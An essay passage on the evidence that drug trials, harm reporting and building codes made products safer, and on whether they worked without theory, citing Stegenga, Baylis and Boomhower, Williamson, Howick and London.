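Stegenga, a philosopher of science, argues that medical research systematically underestimates harms. Investigators design most trials to detect a benefit, so they enrol just enough patients for that purpose and often exclude people who are old or have other illnesses. One team he cites calculated that a set of trials had between a 7% and a 37% chance of detecting serious harms. Trials commonly aim for at least an 80% chance of detecting a benefit.

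The choice of what to count can also hide a harm. When evidence emerged that rosiglitazone might cause heart attacks, its manufacturer funded a large trial called RECORD. The main outcome combined cardiovascular deaths with hospital stays for any cardiovascular cause, including many that probably had nothing to do with the drug. Suppose 2% of patients have a heart attack on an older treatment and 3% on a new drug. A trial needs about 3,800 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the investigators also count unrelated hospital stays in another 12% of each group, the rates become 14% and 15%, and the trial needs about 19,400 per group. The patients in RECORD were also unusually healthy, with a heart attack rate about 40% below that of similar people with diabetes.

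Trials miss other harms because their measurements are too coarse. On a scale often used in antidepressant trials, patients score 3 for suicidal thoughts and 4 for a suicide attempt. If a drug turned passing thoughts of suicide into constant ones, the score would still be 3.

Stegenga is most worried about first trials in humans, because companies rarely publish the ones that go badly. Suppose researchers have tested 100 related molecules and found 30 harmful, but have published results for only 5 of those 30 and 40 of the other 70. Anyone reading the published results will think 11% (5/45) of such molecules are harmful, when the true figure is 30%. The next team will then start a trial with too little caution.

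These arguments make it very likely that drugs are more harmful than the published trials suggest. They don't show that the harms outweigh the benefits, though a regulator who underestimates the harms may get that balance wrong. Researchers did eventually find many of the harms Stegenga uses as examples, often after the drug went on sale. He cites an argument that this later evidence deserves more weight than many doctors give it. Doctors can't steer vulnerable patients away from a drug to avoid a danger nobody knows about, so comparisons without random assignment are less biased for unexpected harms than for intended benefits.

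Reporting is the easiest part to improve. Of 133 trial reports published in leading medical journals in 2006, 47% contained no information about patients who dropped out because of adverse events. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) has since updated the guideline on reporting harms. Better reports will help readers, but they won't increase the number of patients in a small trial.

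### Whether the institutions made the difference

Over the past century people also became richer, materials improved, and doctors and engineers received better training. Any of these could have made products safer without new rules. To isolate the effect of regulation, researchers need to compare similar products that faced the same danger, some covered by the rules and some not.

In 1991 a fire in the hills of Oakland, California, killed 25 people. The state then required fire-resistant roofs on new homes in many dangerous areas, and in 2008 it added rules for walls, windows and vents. Baylis and Boomhower (2021), in *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire. A home built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to be destroyed than one built in 1990, a drop from roughly 40% to 24%.

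Newer homes seem to have survived because of the codes rather than because builders were using better materials anyway. The improvement appeared right after the codes changed, and nothing similar happened in other states or in the parts of California that the codes did not cover. Builders in Oregon and Arizona could buy the same roofs, and public campaigns urged homeowners there to protect their houses, but information and better products were apparently not enough without a rule. The codes also protected neighbouring homes, since a house was about 2.5 percentage points less likely to burn down if the one within 10 metres of it met the code.

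The evidence from Florida is more mixed. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, estimate that the state's 2001 code cut windstorm losses by up to 72%. They used insurance claims for whole postal areas, so they could not compare neighbouring houses as Baylis and Boomhower did. Dehring and Halek (2013), in *Coastal Building Codes and Hurricane Damage*, studied houses that Hurricane Charley hit in 2004. Some houses built after new coastal rules took effect were damaged more than similar older ones, because federal flood rules allowed weaker foundations and lower floors than the county's earlier code.

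A code also needs someone to enforce it. Ambraseys and Bilham (2011), in *Corruption kills*, calculated that 83% of deaths from building collapse in earthquakes over the previous 30 years occurred in "anomalously corrupt" countries. *Tackle corruption to cut earthquake deaths*, a news summary of their work, explains that these countries are more corrupt than their income per person would predict, so poverty alone does not account for the pattern. A few very deadly earthquakes can dominate a total like this, and corrupt countries may differ from others in other ways. But corruption could plausibly contribute to these deaths, because each stage of construction covers up the one before. A builder who leaves out steel can hide the omission under concrete and paint unless an honest inspector checks before the concrete is poured.

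The effect of drug regulation is harder to isolate because a national law covers every manufacturer at once. Regulated and unregulated manufacturers can't be compared side by side, as two houses on one street can. The best evidence comes from mistakes that well-trained doctors made and trials corrected. One study compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen after the menopause with 3,437 who did not, and the hormone seemed to reduce deaths from every cause except cancer. Other studies had similar results, laboratory work suggested how oestrogen might protect the heart, and doctors prescribed it widely.

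Women who did not take the hormone were also more likely to be murdered, a clue that the two groups led different lives and that the comparison between them was misleading. In 2002 a randomized trial indicated that hormone therapy increased deaths from heart disease and stroke, though some researchers still think it may help women in their fifties. More wealth or training would probably not have exposed the mistake, since prosperous hospitals and expert doctors were making it. Cases like this show that trials prevented some harm, but they don't show how much of the overall improvement in drug safety was due to trials.

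### Whether they did it without theory

In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), the philosophers Russo and Williamson argued that researchers in the health sciences normally need evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism to establish that one thing causes another. If they are right, a trial that showed only a correlation between a drug and an effect would not normally be enough to establish that the drug caused the effect.

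Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, argues that evidence of a mechanism helps to rule out other explanations of a correlation, such as chance, biased measurement or a hidden common cause. For example, two large studies found that the heaviest users of mobile phones had more of certain cancers. The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer did not consider the connection established, because the evidence for a mechanism was weak and chance or bias was a more likely explanation. In 2002 the agency also found too little evidence to say that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, itself caused cancer. Some years later it accepted that the acid was a cause, despite hardly any new evidence from patients, because laboratory scientists had worked out much more of the mechanism.

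Howick replies that doctors have rightly accepted several treatments based on good comparisons alone. Besides aspirin, he cites general anaesthesia, which doctors still don't fully understand, and electrical stimulation of the brain, which suppresses tremors in Parkinson's disease although nobody is sure how. Insisting on knowing the mechanism can also lead to deaths. In the nineteenth century Ignaz Semmelweis showed that antiseptic procedures reduced deadly infections in new mothers, but other doctors rejected the finding, arguably because there was no germ theory yet to explain it.

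Howick offers what his title calls a "qualified defense" of reasoning from mechanisms. He thinks such reasoning can be enough to show that a treatment works when researchers know every important step in the mechanism and have allowed for the body's complexity. For instance, a large goitre can press on the windpipe. Doctors knew that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, so they could be confident that it would improve breathing. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that it did.

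Williamson replies to Howick's examples that his own thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not a description of it. If enough good trials consistently find a large effect and nothing else can explain it, the trials themselves show that a mechanism exists. He adds that these conditions are very rarely met. Howick finds this circular because it assumes that any effect a trial reveals has a mechanism.

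Williamson's reading makes the thesis easier to defend but barely weakens the historical claim, because investigators can, at least occasionally, satisfy it with trials alone and never learn how the drug works. Aspirin and anaesthesia are convincing counterexamples to the stronger reading, which requires investigators to know the details of how a drug works. In *Mechanistic evidence*, Illari (2011) similarly accepts two weaker versions of the thesis and rejects the stronger ones.

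Background theory still affects which trial results people believe. In 2000 a researcher randomly divided 3,393 people who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before the prayer. Williamson thinks we reject the result because nothing known to science could produce it. Howick thinks the trial's own weaknesses are enough reason to reject it, since deaths were similar in both groups, the differences were small, and the researcher may have picked favourable outcomes afterwards. Both reasons are good, but few readers would have looked so hard for weaknesses if the treatment had been an antibiotic.

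Theory can also make a trial unnecessary. Some newborn babies' lungs are too immature to supply their blood with oxygen, but a machine can oxygenate the blood outside the body. Early studies suggested that the machine raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors knew exactly how it worked. Researchers still ran at least five randomized trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson considers the trials unnecessary, and he seems to be right, given the size of the effect and the clear mechanism.

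Building codes for structures mostly depend on theory. A designer can use the rule for a floor beam without deriving it, but the committee that wrote the rule needed mechanics and statistics. Some rules rely on direct tests instead. To earn California's top fire rating, a roof must resist catching fire for 90 minutes while a burning brand a foot square sits on it in a strong wind. The builder needs no theory of fire to pass, although research on how houses ignite helps explain why roofs are worth testing.

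### Tested products and untested combinations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine is right to value demonstrated accuracy over explanation. He was defending the use of opaque diagnostic software, but many of his examples are ordinary treatments. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of a cancerous breast as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect them. The investigators stopped the trial early because these people had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, though nobody is sure how it works.

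London thinks medical theories are often less reliable than the test results they are supposed to explain. He considers structural engineering different because engineers understand the relevant causes much more completely. Where that understanding is lacking, he would limit each product to the uses for which tests have shown it works.

Zittrain's worry about intellectual debt concerns what happens when people use many tested products together, which London's advice doesn't cover. If doctors have 20 drugs to choose from, they can combine them in 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A 21st drug adds 20 pairs and 190 triples. If a company tests each drug on about 1,800 people, a typical number before approval, testing 20 drugs takes 36,000 people. Testing every pair on the same scale would take 342,000, and testing every triple more than 2 million.

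The two arguments are compatible. London is right about a single drug with a defined use, because a trial can answer the question directly. But following his advice for every combination of drugs would soon become impossible, and theory is valuable partly because it shows which combinations to ignore. Suppose pharmacologists know that four enzymes break down the 20 drugs, with five drugs depending on each enzyme. If drugs interact only when they compete for the same enzyme, each group of five contains 10 pairs and 10 triples, so only 40 pairs and 40 triples need attention. This shortcut fails if two drugs interact in some other way, for example because both slow the heart. Engineers have a better shortcut for ordinary frames, because they can calculate the forces from snow and wind separately and add them, without building a test frame for every combination.

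Patients never take most of the 1,140 possible three-drug combinations. That leaves fewer to study, but the rare ones are harder to study because they may have too few users for anyone to notice a pattern. Doctors then have to rely on theory or on reports from the first patients harmed.

### When the institutions work

Trials, harm reporting and design rules have been most successful under five conditions:

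- **There are many comparable cases.** Baylis and Boomhower could measure the effect of California's codes because fires had reached thousands of similar houses.
- **People can recognise the harm.** Stegenga points out that if a drug made each patient two pounds heavier, neither patients nor doctors would be likely to blame the drug, even if millions took it.
- **Each failure does limited damage.** The TGN1412 trial was a disaster for six men, but it ended there.
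- **Designs change more slowly than evidence arrives.** Californians were still building much the same kinds of houses when the lessons of the 1991 fire reached the roofing rules a few years later.
- **An authority can see the product and stop it.** Corrupt inspectors let builders hide weak structures that later collapsed in earthquakes.

Regulators and investigators can sometimes create a missing condition. If the TGN1412 investigators had given the drug to one man and waited two days, they would have harmed one person instead of six. A laboratory rating for roofs makes thousands of products comparable. But nobody can create earlier examples of a bridge longer than any built before, so its engineers have to depend much more on theory.
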